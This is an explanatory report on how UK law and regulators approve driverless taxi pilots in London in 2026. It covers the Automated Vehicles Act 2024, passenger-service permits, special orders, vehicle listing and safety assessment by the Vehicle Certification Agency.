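# The UK's plan to allow driverless taxi pilots in London in 2026: the law and the approvals operators need

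## What did the government promise, and why did the law need to change?

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries paying passengers with software doing all the driving and nobody at the wheel. Several cities in the United States and China have robotaxi services. Europe had none in October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an inquiry by members of the city's elected assembly. London could be the first European city to have one. Since late 2023, British ministers have named a series of dates by which driverless cars might be on the road.

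Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, held an event at the London Transport Museum on 28 January 2026. It said that a pilot service would begin in April and that the public could use the full service as early as September. Both dates depended on the government, which said it planned to change regulations in the second half of 2026 to let driverless taxis operate in London. It did not give a more exact date, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026), a report by a road safety organisation whose director was at the event.

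Lilian Greenwood, the local transport minister, was also there and said the government was supporting Waymo and other operators through "our passenger pilots, and pro-innovation regulations". Highways News' *Waymo to launch driverless taxis in UK in September* also quotes her as saying that the cars would have to meet strict safety standards, "including protection from hacking and cyber threats", before they could use UK roads. News sites were still repeating the statement without a date in February, including Filenews in *Driverless Robotic Taxis in London from September* (2026).

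It is unclear which regulations the government meant. The IET, the engineers' professional body, took them to be regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), which sets the full British framework for self-driving vehicles. But ministers had a different timetable. *Next step on the UK rollout of self-driving vehicles* (2025), a UK government press release of 4 December, scheduled passenger pilots for spring 2026, a further consultation for the second half of 2026, and the finished framework for the second half of 2027. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, kept to the spring date in February. On 11 February he told a peer that no permits existed because the permit scheme had not yet started (Hendy (2026), in *Driverless Vehicles*), and on 19 February he again gave spring as the date when asked about driverless taxis in London by late 2026 (Hendy (2026), in *Taxis*).

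The January wording therefore looks like a loose summary, since the second half of 2026 fits the planned consultation better than any change in the taxi rules. The regulations that the pilots needed came into force on 15 May 2026, before the promised period began.

### How the target date moved

In December 2023, the government of the day said that cars able to handle some driving tasks alone, with a person ready to step in, could be on UK roads by the end of 2026, according to *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026), a background paper for the London Assembly. Mark Harper, then Transport Secretary, repeated the year when the 2024 Act became law on 20 May 2024, saying that self-driving vehicles could reach British roads "as soon as 2026" (Department for Transport, *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026*, 2024). He made no specific promise about taxis.

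The government changed in July 2024, and the date slipped. By May 2025 the Department for Transport (DfT) had told the BBC that it would implement the legislation "in the second half of 2027", a year later than Harper had hoped, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won’t get UK green light until 2027*. The department said it was looking at short-term trials and pilots in the meantime.

Those pilots became policy within weeks. On 10 June 2025, Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander announced in *Driving innovation* (2025) that companies could run small "taxi- and bus-like" services without a safety driver from spring 2026, a year earlier than planned. A safety driver is a person who watches the road and can take over from the software. Greenwood (2025) told Parliament the same day that the pilots could take paying passengers, subject to a consultation, which ran from 21 July to 28 September.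 The wider rollout was still planned for the second half of 2027. The BBC's *Uber brings forward trialling driverless taxis in UK* described the government as changing its rules "once again".

From June 2025 the government had two target dates, one for small pilots and one for the full Act, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them up. When Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would come to London, Alexander welcomed it "under our proposed piloting scheme" (Waymo, 2025), not under the permanent framework, which did not exist yet. As late as 23 February 2026, the Associated Press reported that the government's robotaxi trials would start in the spring (Chan, 2026).

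The economic case barely changed, although the dates did. In announcements in May 2024, June 2025 and December 2025, both governments cited an industry worth up to £42 billion by 2035 and about 38,000 new jobs.

### Why a taxi with no driver did not fit the older law

Companies have been able to test self-driving technology on British roads for more than a decade. The Department for Transport reviewed the existing legislation in February 2015 and concluded that road testing was possible "providing a test driver is present and takes responsibility" for safe operation. Its code of practice on trials, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), keeps the same condition. The department first published the code in February 2019 and, according to its update history, last revised it on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify its requirements for safety drivers.

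Under the November 2023 text of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice*, a company does not need a permit or a bond to run a trial. It does need a roadworthy vehicle, suitable insurance, and a driver or operator who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". That person may be outside the car, so the driving seat can in principle be empty, but they must monitor both the road and the vehicle's systems and be able to step in even if the software gives no warning.

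The safety driver is also legally the driver. In May 2025, a BBC reporter rode across central London in a car fitted with software from Wayve, a British developer. The safety driver never had to touch the controls in 30 minutes, but he was as responsible for the car as any other driver.

Until 2026, a company running a trial could carry passengers for money only if it also held the ordinary licence for a taxi, private hire or bus service, and those licences are designed for vehicles with drivers. A taxi, such as a London black cab, can pick up people who hail it in the street. A private hire vehicle, such as an Uber, is a licensed car and driver that customers must book in advance. In London, a licensed private hire driver must occupy the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, according to The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still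 has a driver in the seat* (2026). A remote operator might therefore comply with the code of practice but still not meet private hire licensing rules, however good its software.

A third obstacle was Regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, which restricts leaving a motor vehicle unattended. DfT expects a car with nobody at the wheel to breach it.

These difficulties were part of a more general one: when nobody is driving, someone else has to be legally accountable for safety. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the field and reported in 2022. According to Lewis, they concluded that the law could no longer hold mainly the human driver responsible for safety on the road.

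In Part 5 of the 2024 Act, Parliament created a separate national permit for automated passenger services (the APS permit) rather than rewriting taxi law. Ministers gave the same reason for this choice each time. Alexander (2025), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, told Parliament that the scheme was meant to address the "complexities" of applying taxi, private hire and bus legislation to services without a driver. That legislation does not apply to a service if the company holds a permit and uses only the vehicles and area the permit covers.

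Companies may still try ordinary licensing, but the UK government warns in its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), that this may be "difficult and cumbersome". The government also expects most permitted services to resemble private hire, with customers booking through an app, which would make these "driverless taxis" closer to an Uber than to a black cab.

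### Trials and pilots

In the 2026 rules, "trial" and "pilot" mean different things, and a company needs different approvals for each. Press reports have used the two words almost interchangeably.

A trial is a test with a safety driver who is ready to take control and is legally the driver. Trials fall under the code of practice. The UK government gave two examples in December 2025: road shuttles in Milton Keynes, and cars that move baggage between terminals at Heathrow. In one London trial in 2023, Wayve and the supermarket chain Asda delivered groceries in Park Royal, in the west of the city, with a Wayve safety driver and an Asda employee in the vehicle.

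Under the government's 2026 scheme, a pilot is a small deployment with no safety driver. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), its 31 March guidance for applicants, excludes any car that needs a person to control it while the software is engaged, or to monitor it with a view to urgent intervention. Control-room staff may still help a car that is stuck, but only with advice.

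One company's plan can include both a trial and a pilot. When Uber announced its London scheme in June 2025, it intended to start with a human in the driver's seat and remove that person later, according to Fortune's *Uber to launch self-driving taxis in London* (2025). The article calls the whole scheme a pilot, but in the government's terms the first phase would be a trial and only the second a pilot.

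Operators that use safety drivers can also apply for an APS permit, because section 82 of the 2024 Act covers both vehicles designed to travel autonomously and vehicles being trialled with the aim of developing them. These operators have less need of a permit, however, because ordinary private hire licensing is still available to them.

### Who decides, and what an operator needs

Four public bodies matter most in London:

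- DfT makes the policy and the regulations, and its head, the Secretary of State for Transport, holds the legal power to list vehicles and grant permits.
- The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), part of DfT, assesses whether a vehicle can safely drive itself.
- The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), also part of DfT, handles permit applications and then monitors the services on the road.
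- Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the Mayor, licenses the capital's taxis and private hire vehicles and must consent before a taxi-like service there gets a permit.

This significantly shifts power away from the city. TfL licenses ordinary minicab firms, but national government issues the permits for driverless ones. TfL also has no say over trials of the technology, which the London Assembly Transport Committee has complained about.

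The law firm Jones Day (2026) calls the result a "multi-layered approvals pathway". An operator needs everything in this table to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

| Approval | What it does | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval and registration | Shows that the car meets the technical requirements for road vehicles and puts it on the national register | VCA for type approval; the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency for registration |
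| Vehicle special order | Lets the car be used although it breaks named rules, such as the one on unattended vehicles | VCA, for the Secretary of State |
| Listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | Recognises the car as one that can safely drive itself | The Secretary of State |
| APS permit | Allows the operator to carry passengers | DVSA, for the Secretary of State, and only with TfL's consent |

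The Secretary of State may list a car only if it can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so on British roads. A driverless car that breaches the rule on unattended vehicles would fail the second condition, and the special order removes that obstacle. VCA therefore uses the same evidence to consider both the order and the listing. Registration happens at two points, because a car can be registered as self-driving only after it has been listed.

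DVSA uses the permit process to examine the service that passengers would use, while VCA tests the software. Hendy told Parliament on 18 February 2026 that agencies would assess both "the service and the technology" before any car could carry passengers under a permit. A company with an excellent car could therefore still be unable to sell rides in London if it did not get a permit.

As of December 2026, the permit route has been open for more than six months, and the government still plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. No fully driverless passenger service had launched in London by October. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that the rides Uber and Wayve had been selling since September still carried licensed drivers.

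## Which laws have changed, and which wait until 2027?

Most of Britain's new law on self-driving vehicles is not yet in force. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, but only Part 7, which covers general matters such as how ministers make regulations, took effect that day, according to the Act's explanatory notes. The rest takes effect on dates that ministers set in commencement regulations, which bring named sections into force.

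Ministers issued regulations in December 2025 and April 2026 that brought the permit scheme into force and left nearly everything else for 2027. Until then, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act) partly fills the gap.

### How the complete Act is meant to work

Under the finished system, a driverless taxi will need an authorisation for the vehicle, a licence for the company overseeing its journeys, and a permit to carry passengers.

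The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it passes what the Act calls the self-driving test. Its designers must intend a feature of the vehicle to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. Each of those words has a definition:

- A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.
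- It travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard.
- It travels "legally" if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The risk does not have to be zero.

The test also depends on place and conditions. A car might pass for inner London in dry weather but fail for country lanes in snow, so each authorisation must name the locations and circumstances in which the car can drive itself.

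It must also state whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who can take over when it signals them to. The car must give that person enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal with a failure to respond. Driverless taxis will use the "no-user-in-charge" mode, in which nobody aboard has this job.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for the driving system. The UK government expects this to be the system's developer or the car's manufacturer. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and after approval it must ensure that the car still passes the test despite software updates and wear. If the car commits a traffic infraction or stops meeting the requirements, the Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. The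 Secretary of State may also suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate.

A licensed no-user-in-charge operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys. If a taxi got stuck in the middle of a junction, for example, the operator would have to notice and get it moved. If a faulty software update had caused the stop, the self-driving entity would have to deal with the update. One company may hold both roles, and a robotaxi developer that runs its own fleet probably would.

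The permit holder is responsible for the passenger service. The UK government expects permit conditions to eventually focus on matters such as safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality, because authorised self-driving entities and licensed operators will look after vehicle safety. Neither exists yet, so during the pilots the permit holder and its partners must also update the software, maintain the cars and respond to problems.

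The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act, even if the rest of the Act is ready, until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Secretary of State must use these principles to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under section 2, they must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Secretary of State must consult industry, road users and road safety groups before Parliament approves the statement.

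### What ministers brought into force early

The first commencement regulations, published on 18 December 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. They updated two existing offences to cover vehicle software, according to *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The offence of tampering with a vehicle now covers equipment for autonomous control and the software stored in it. The law on vehicle parts now treats software as a part, and installing software as fitting a part.

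The same regulations brought sections 78, 88 and 89 into force, but only so that ministers could use them to make regulations. Sections 88 and 89 concern permits, so ministers could write the detailed permit rules before the permit scheme existed and start both on the same day.

On 15 May 2026, the second commencement regulations (SI 2026/437) brought into force almost all of Part 5, which covers permits. The Secretary of State had issued the regulations on 20 April. They also brought in section 93. According to Digital Policy Alert, this section lets ministers require the authorities that make local traffic rules to supply information about those rules, so that it can reach self-driving vehicles.

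The main provision of Part 5 not yet in force is section 84, on civil sanctions. Once it is in force, the authorities will be able to issue compliance notices and financial penalties to a permit holder that breaches an obligation in its permit, or that leads passengers to think the permit covers a service when it does not. Two parts of section 89 that deal with the same penalties are also not yet in force. During the pilots, DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit, but it cannot use the Act's system of fines. That may work for a handful of small services, although withdrawing a permit is a drastic response to a minor breach.

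| Provision | What it does | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Part 7 | General matters, including how ministers make regulations | 20 May 2024 |
| Sections 55 and 56 | Extend older offences to software | 1 January 2026 |
| Sections 78, 88 and 89, for making regulations only | Let ministers write rules on marketing terms and permits | 1 January 2026 |
| Part 5, except section 84 and linked provisions | Creates the APS permit | 15 May 2026 |
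| Section 93 | Lets ministers require information about local traffic rules | 15 May 2026 |
| Section 84 | Civil sanctions for permit holders | Not at 12 June 2026 |
| Part 1 | Authorisation, self-driving entities, operator licences and safety principles | Not at 12 June 2026; due in the second half of 2027 |

### Which services can have a permit

Section 82 allows permits for vehicles designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and for those used in trials to develop such vehicles.

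Because of the wording on trials, using a safety driver or an early prototype doesn't prevent a company from getting a permit. Otherwise either might, because a car is not travelling autonomously, in the Act's sense, while a safety driver watches the road and stands ready to intervene, and an early prototype might not count as designed for autonomous travel.

For the vehicle, Section 82 also requires only that a company designed it to drive itself or is testing it for that purpose. The company must prove that the car can drive itself safely to get it listed, but not to get a permit. A permit alone is therefore not evidence that officials have approved the company's software.

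Each permit must state the areas and vehicles it covers, how long it lasts, and any conditions. The conditions can restrict the service, for example by limiting its hours, or impose duties on the company.

Permits are currently optional, which is why Uber and Wayve could launch without one. A company can seek a permit now to be exempt from taxi, private hire and bus law. Once operator licensing begins, ministers will also be able to require licensed operators to hold a permit before they carry passengers. The UK government expects to impose this requirement when the Act is fully implemented, which would make permits compulsory for all self-driving passenger services.

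### What a permit changes

The exemption from taxi, private hire and bus law in section 83 applies "for any purpose". The oldest statute it displaces dates from 1847.

In London, the main effect is on private hire law. An ordinary private hire service needs separate licences for the company taking bookings, the car and the driver. A driverless service has nobody to hold the driver's licence, but a company with a permit doesn't need any of the three.

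A company would lose the protection of section 83 if it carried a passenger outside its permitted area or used a model of car that its permit did not cover. The ordinary licensing rules would then apply, and the ride would probably count as an unlicensed private hire journey.

Section 83 covers taxis as well as private hire vehicles, and the definition of an automated passenger service does not mention advance booking. The Act therefore does not appear to rule out hailing a driverless car in the street, although DVSA could restrict this through permit conditions.

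The exemption covers only passenger licensing. Traffic law, the rules on how vehicles are built and used, and insurance law still apply.

### The Permit Regulations

The Act leaves much of the detail of the permit scheme to secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. For permits, these are the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026 (the Permit Regulations). According to the UK government's guidance, they cover:

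- the maximum length of a permit, which is five years, and when its holder can apply to renew it
- when and how DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit
- how a permit holder can ask for an internal review of a decision
- how the authorities and companies collect, share and protect information.

The 2025 consultation on the scheme drew 169 responses, according to Digital Policy Alert, but led to only one change in the regulations. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament on 23 April 2026 that the government had widened the range of information that emergency responders can receive. This information now includes material not directly about safety, so that responders know how to deal with an incident involving a driverless car.

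Siddartha Khastgir (2026), who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick's manufacturing group, welcomed the regulations as "a landmark moment for the UK" in *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. But he warned that they need a standard framework for the content and format of the data that operators share. Without one, each company could report in its own way. This is a serious weakness because the pilots are meant to produce evidence, and officials cannot compare two companies' records if the companies count emergency stops differently.

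### How closely Parliament looked

Lightwood's department laid the Permit Regulations before Parliament on 23 April, and they came into force on 15 May. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that they followed the "made negative" procedure, in which a minister signs regulations into law before presenting them to Parliament. They stand unless either House votes to annul them, normally within 40 days. According to UK Parliament, the count stops when both Houses are away. That period has passed, and the regulations remain in force.

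Neither House therefore had to vote for the rules before they took effect. This is common for detailed regulations, and Parliament had already debated the permit scheme when it passed the Act. But the statement of safety principles will get much more scrutiny, because it cannot take effect until both Houses approve it.

The most notable scrutiny came from the House of Lords, where the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) drew the Permit Regulations "to the special attention of the House". The report did the same for only one other instrument, on student support, and gave nine others shorter information paragraphs. The committee, which examines new regulations, can flag them for several reasons, including that they are politically or legally important or may not fully achieve their aims. Parliament's online record of the regulations notes the committee's decision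 but not its reason, so the flag alone does not show that the committee found a fault.

The report also came too late to influence the start of the scheme. The committee published it on 22 May, a week after the regulations took effect and the day applications for the pilots opened. It advised the House and could not block the regulations.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the evidence behind new regulation, rated the government's early analysis of its options "green" on 26 June 2025, almost a month before the public consultation opened. The rating meant that the case for regulating was fit for purpose, but the committee was judging the analysis, not the policy. The department's final impact assessment is dated 16 April 2026, a week before it laid the regulations.

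### Why the 2018 Act stands in until 2027

Part 5 came into force before the Part 1 system for authorising self-driving vehicles. A Part 5 permit lets a company carry passengers, but someone still has to decide whether the car can drive itself. In the finished system, that decision will be made through authorisation under Part 1. Authorisation is not yet in force, and even if it were, ministers could not use it until Parliament approves the safety principles.

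The government turned to the 2018 Act, which Parliament passed mainly to ensure that an insurer pays when a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself. The Act requires the Secretary of State to keep a list of cars that count as self-driving, so that people know which cars the insurance rule covers.

For the pilots, this list takes the place of authorisation, and the insurance rules apply to every car on it. The government intends to replace the list with the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

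Listing does less than the system it stands in for. It does not create a licensed operator or an authorised self-driving entity with continuing duties under the 2024 Act. The government has to secure similar duties by other means, chiefly through permits and its agreements with pilot companies. Listing also does not depend on the statement of safety principles, so driverless taxis could carry paying passengers in London before Parliament has voted on the principles for deciding how safe such cars must be.

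A reasonable argument for this order is that the pilots are small and ministers want evidence from them before completing the permanent rules. But it means the pilots rely heavily on VCA's assessment, which covers decisions that the 2024 Act divides between several bodies and a vote in Parliament.

Parliament anticipated some overlap between the two Acts. Part 4 of the 2024 Act restricts how companies may market vehicles as self-driving. If those restrictions start before the older list is removed, section 81 treats listed vehicles as authorised under those restrictions.

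### Did the law change in the second half of 2026?

In January, the government said it would change regulations in the second half of 2026. The permit scheme opened on 15 May, about six weeks before that period began. From that date, a company with the right approvals could lawfully run a driverless taxi service.

The further regulations that ministers made after 1 July give taxi operators no new permission. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary of 28 July, the government laid the Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 on 7 July, and they take effect on 7 January 2027. From that date, companies marketing vehicles to users in the UK may apply words such as "driverless", "self-driving" and "autonomous" only to vehicles that the Secretary of State has listed or authorised. A carmaker will still be able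 to advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one feature and does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

These advertising rules aim to stop drivers from believing that a car with advanced driver assistance can be left to drive itself. A company does not need them to launch a taxi service.

No new route opened in the autumn. The permit scheme was the only route for driverless cars that The Next Web described on 4 September, and the London Assembly Transport Committee described the same arrangement in October.

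The legislation therefore came earlier than the January statement had said. London still had no driverless taxis by the autumn because operators lacked approval for their own cars and services, not because legislation was missing.

### What the government must still make

Full implementation needs much more than a final set of commencement regulations. The government still has to produce:

- a final statement of safety principles, for both Houses to approve
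- regulations on authorisation, including the requirements for self-driving entities and how companies apply
- regulations on the licensing of no-user-in-charge operators
- rules on the information that these companies must collect and share.

On 17 June 2026 the government published draft safety principles and opened a consultation, which closed on 9 September. Like the Act, the draft sets the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. An earlier call for evidence on the wider framework asked about type approval, authorisation, data, cyber security, enforcement and incident investigation. It closed on 5 March, and the government had not published its response by the end of July, according to a review by Simmons & Simmons.

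The Permit Regulations came into force on 15 May 2026, almost ten months after the government opened its consultation on them on 21 July 2025. This gives a rough guide to how long the remaining rules could take. At the same pace, regulations that went to consultation at the end of December 2026 would take effect in late October 2027, within the government's target of the second half of 2027. But the authorisation and licensing rules are larger and more technical than the Permit Regulations, which were fairly short and covered a subject that ministers had chosen to speed up. A delay of a little over two months would push the remaining rules into 2028.

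## How is a car approved to drive with nobody at the wheel?

Until the full authorisation system exists, companies that want to run cars without a driver must follow the process in the Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, dated 31 March 2026. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) describes the scheme as the first lawful route for fully driverless commercial services in Great Britain. The scheme doesn't cover Northern Ireland because Northern Ireland has its own highway code and road safety law.

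The guidance has no legal force of its own, and DfT has warned that it may change as officials learn from the first applications. DfT gives no timetable for a decision, but the order of events is clear enough. A company talks to officials, applies, and goes through a preliminary assessment. The next steps are vehicle approval and registration, the special order, and listing.

### Early talks and the preliminary assessment

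DfT expects "significant pre-engagement" before a company applies. The company meets VCA, DVSA and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's policy team for this technology. They ask the company about its vehicle, its automated driving system, the organisations that will support the cars on the road, its commercial plans and whom it has consulted. These talks can prevent a wasted application. For example, a company whose cars still need a safety driver would learn that the code of practice on trials applies to it instead.

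The written application describes the service, the area, the key dates and the vehicles, including any modifications. It must also set out the system's operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions the company designed it for. Other parts cover maintenance, remote operations, plans for incidents and the legal exemptions the company wants.

Officials then check that the application is complete and look for signs that the organisation and its technology are ready. They may ask to see the car drive. At this stage they are only deciding whether the evidence justifies a full assessment, so an organisation that passes has not yet shown that its car is safe.

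### Vehicle approval and registration

A car normally needs an approval certificate before it can go on the national register. The certificate shows that the car meets technical requirements for things such as brakes and lights. Under type approval, the authority approves a design, and the manufacturer can build any number of cars to that design. Under individual vehicle approval, an examiner checks a single car. DfT also mentions multi-stage approval, which suits a vehicle that one company builds and another completes or converts. A company can register a prototype without approval, but only for restricted purposes.

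This step has little to do with how well the software drives. An ordinary family car passes it too.

DfT thinks that vehicles built only for self-driving, with no driver's seat or no manual controls, are unlikely to get approval under the current routes, because nobody has yet adapted the approval regulations, which are written for vehicles with drivers. For example, an examiner has no obvious way to apply a rule about what the driver can see in the mirrors to a car that has no driver. London's first driverless taxis will therefore probably still have a steering wheel.

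Britain's approval routes were still out of date when DfT published its guidance in March, but work to update them is under way. The transport research company TRL has drafted rules for new categories of automated vehicle. TRL's *Approval Standards for AVs Non ADS Requirements* also outlines a six-step approval process between the manufacturer and VCA, with options for mass production, smaller series and single vehicles. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

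### Why a driverless car needs a special order

Under regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, nobody may leave a motor vehicle on a road without a licensed driver attending it, unless they have stopped the engine and set the parking brake. A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger would break this rule for the whole journey, because it has nobody aboard, its motor is running and its brake is off.

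The Vehicle Certification Agency can exempt a vehicle from certain rules by issuing a vehicle special order under section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. The agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* says an order can cover the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 and the Road Vehicles Lighting Regulations 1989.

An order exempts a vehicle only from the rules the order lists, as the government tells the emergency services in *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*. If a company overlooks a rule that its car breaks, that rule still applies. The order also doesn't change the rest of traffic law, so a driverless taxi has to obey speed limits and red lights.

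For each exemption, the applicant must name the regulation, explain why compliance is impossible or impractical, and describe what it will do instead to keep the vehicle safe. For an exemption from regulation 107, DfT asks for extensive evidence about the vehicle, the safety case, the company's safety management and the operator. Regulation 107 is a short 1986 rule about unattended vehicles, and it has become the legal basis for most of the safety checks in the pilot scheme.

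In *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, the law firm Burges Salmon says it expects self-driving vehicles to need special orders until type approval provides for them.

Each order covers particular vehicles, identified by registration or vehicle identification number, and VCA attaches conditions to suit the deployment. DfT does not guarantee approval even for a strong application, and the Secretary of State makes the final decision. VCA can revoke an order if the company breaks the conditions.

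### The legal test for listing

After VCA grants the order, it recommends the vehicle for listing under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018). Section 1 contains a test with two parts. The Secretary of State must list a vehicle that:

- is, in the Secretary of State's opinion, designed or adapted to be capable of safely driving itself in at least some circumstances or situations
- may lawfully drive itself in public in Britain, at least some of the time.

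A vehicle is "driving itself" when it is in a mode in which no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

The words "at least some circumstances" mean a car would qualify even if it could drive itself only on dry motorways. Hendy described the assessment more strictly in February 2026, when he told Parliament that vehicles for commercial passenger fleets would have to demonstrate that they can safely drive themselves "at all times". This is best read as whenever the car is in service. He cannot have meant in all places and all weather, because DfT asks every applicant to define where and when its system works.

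The Act lets the Secretary of State identify listed vehicles by type, registration details or in some other way, and the official list records only the model or variant. A passenger or police officer therefore cannot use the list to find out where a car can drive itself. The limits on area and weather have to go in the special order and the permit.

The government set up the list of self-driving vehicles with private motorists in mind. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains it alongside systems that take over from the driver on motorway-type roads. The list was still empty on 2 May 2026, four years after the government first published *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), so the first pilot applicants had no successful application to copy.

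Once a car is on the list, its registered keeper can ask the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency to record it as self-driving.

### What remote staff may do

A control room can help a driverless taxi but cannot supervise its driving, because a car that needs monitoring is not "driving itself". Suppose a lorry unloading in a narrow street blocks the taxi's lane. An employee looks through the car's cameras and tells it that it may cross the centre line. This is advice, because the car still has to judge when the gap is safe, steer through it, and brake if a cyclist appears. If the employee had to watch for the cyclist and press a brake button, the car would need monitoring, and DfT would reject it for a pilot because it relied on a safety driver.

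Staff can still monitor the fleet, and it would be hard to do without this, since DfT requires operators to detect and respond to problems with vehicles and passengers during journeys. However, the car must not depend on a person to drive safely. An employee may notice a hazard before the car does, but the company cannot count on this in its case for safety.

VCA will want to see the remote system working as well as read about it. The company has to show the levels of support its cars need, the delay and bandwidth of the connection, and where coverage is poor. It also needs a plan for when the connection drops. Delay matters even when staff only advise, because an employee who sees the street two seconds late may recommend moving into a gap that has already closed.

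The line between advice and control is less clear than DfT makes it sound. Its main requirement is that remote assistance must be "limited to advice only". But in its security section, DfT tells companies to consider whether staff can control vehicle functions, override safety systems or give tactical advice about a vehicle's path. It may also set extra requirements for remote operators who can influence how the car drives. A command to follow a path that an employee has drawn on a screen is somewhere between advice and control. VCA will probably have to decide such cases one at a time.

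### How safe the car has to be

DfT divides its requirements for a special order into four groups.

| Group | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car can do all the driving safely and lawfully, and deals safely with its users. It resists hacking and electromagnetic interference, takes software updates securely and records safety data. Any virtual testing suits its purpose. |
| Safety case | The company has a structured, documented and valid argument, with evidence, for the driving system and how it developed it. |
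| Safety management system | The company has documented processes for managing safety, and they stay in place for the whole pilot. |
| Operator | The operator can deal with problems during journeys, run remote assistance, maintain the cars and their software, insure them, protect its own systems and data, and manage incidents. |

A safety case is the company's argument that the car is safe. For example, the company might claim that the car reliably detects pedestrians at night and support this with test results. A safety management system is how the company keeps the car safe. If a taxi brakes late for a pedestrian in its third month of service, the system should require staff to investigate, correct the fault and check the other cars.

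The operator and the software developer may be different companies. DfT applies the operator requirements to contractors too, so a company cannot avoid them by paying someone else to run its depot or control room.

The most important requirement is that the driving system be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. DfT asks about two sources of risk. The first is malfunction, such as a sensor failing. The second is a system that works as its engineers intended but is not good enough, such as when a camera captures a clear image of a person in fancy dress but the software classifies them as a statue. Conventional vehicle checks mostly cover malfunction, but the second source is at least as important for self-driving software.

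DfT attaches no number to the human comparison. UN experts have discussed how to interpret the same phrase in international rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance treats the phrase as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, taking national differences into account, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is best. One company might compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Another might model how quickly an attentive driver would brake in a given situation and show that its car brakes sooner.

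This flexibility makes sense. A single crash statistic would be weak evidence about the safety of a new system that has driven few miles, and a model of braking does little to show whether a car gets into dangerous situations in the first place. But the flexibility also leaves a lot to VCA's judgement, and two companies could meet the same standard with evidence that nobody can compare directly.

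The standard requires a car to drive better than the average driver. Average crash figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, none of whom was driving carefully and competently. A company that shows only that its cars crash less often than ordinary traffic has therefore not necessarily met the standard.

### How officials test the claims

VCA assesses the driving system in three ways.

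It first audits the company's processes to find out whether the company can produce reliable evidence. Auditors look at how the company manages safety during development and on the road, and whether staff follow the written procedures. They also examine its simulations. If a simulator models every road as dry, its results cannot support a claim about driving in the rain, however many miles the company simulates.

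VCA then checks the company's claims in the safety case against the evidence. Much of this evidence will come from tests of particular scenarios, such as a child running out between parked cars.

Finally, VCA runs confirmatory tests, which DfT calls "spot testing", on real roads, on a track and in simulation. These tests check the company's evidence but could not replace it, because a few weeks of driving would be unlikely to reveal a fault that causes one serious crash in several million miles.

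The approach therefore relies heavily on the applicant's data about its own product. The audit reduces this weakness, because it is harder to mislead someone who has examined how the tests work. The spot tests reduce it further. But DfT sets no minimum distance for the road tests and does not say they must take place where the taxis will operate. That could matter in London. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety studies from American cities would hold for London's complex road network. Tests on London's streets would be one way to find out.

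Companies can also propose a different method of assessment, but they must explain why the usual one is not feasible or appropriate and why theirs is equivalent. This makes sense for a technology that is still developing, although it gives companies some influence over how officials judge them.

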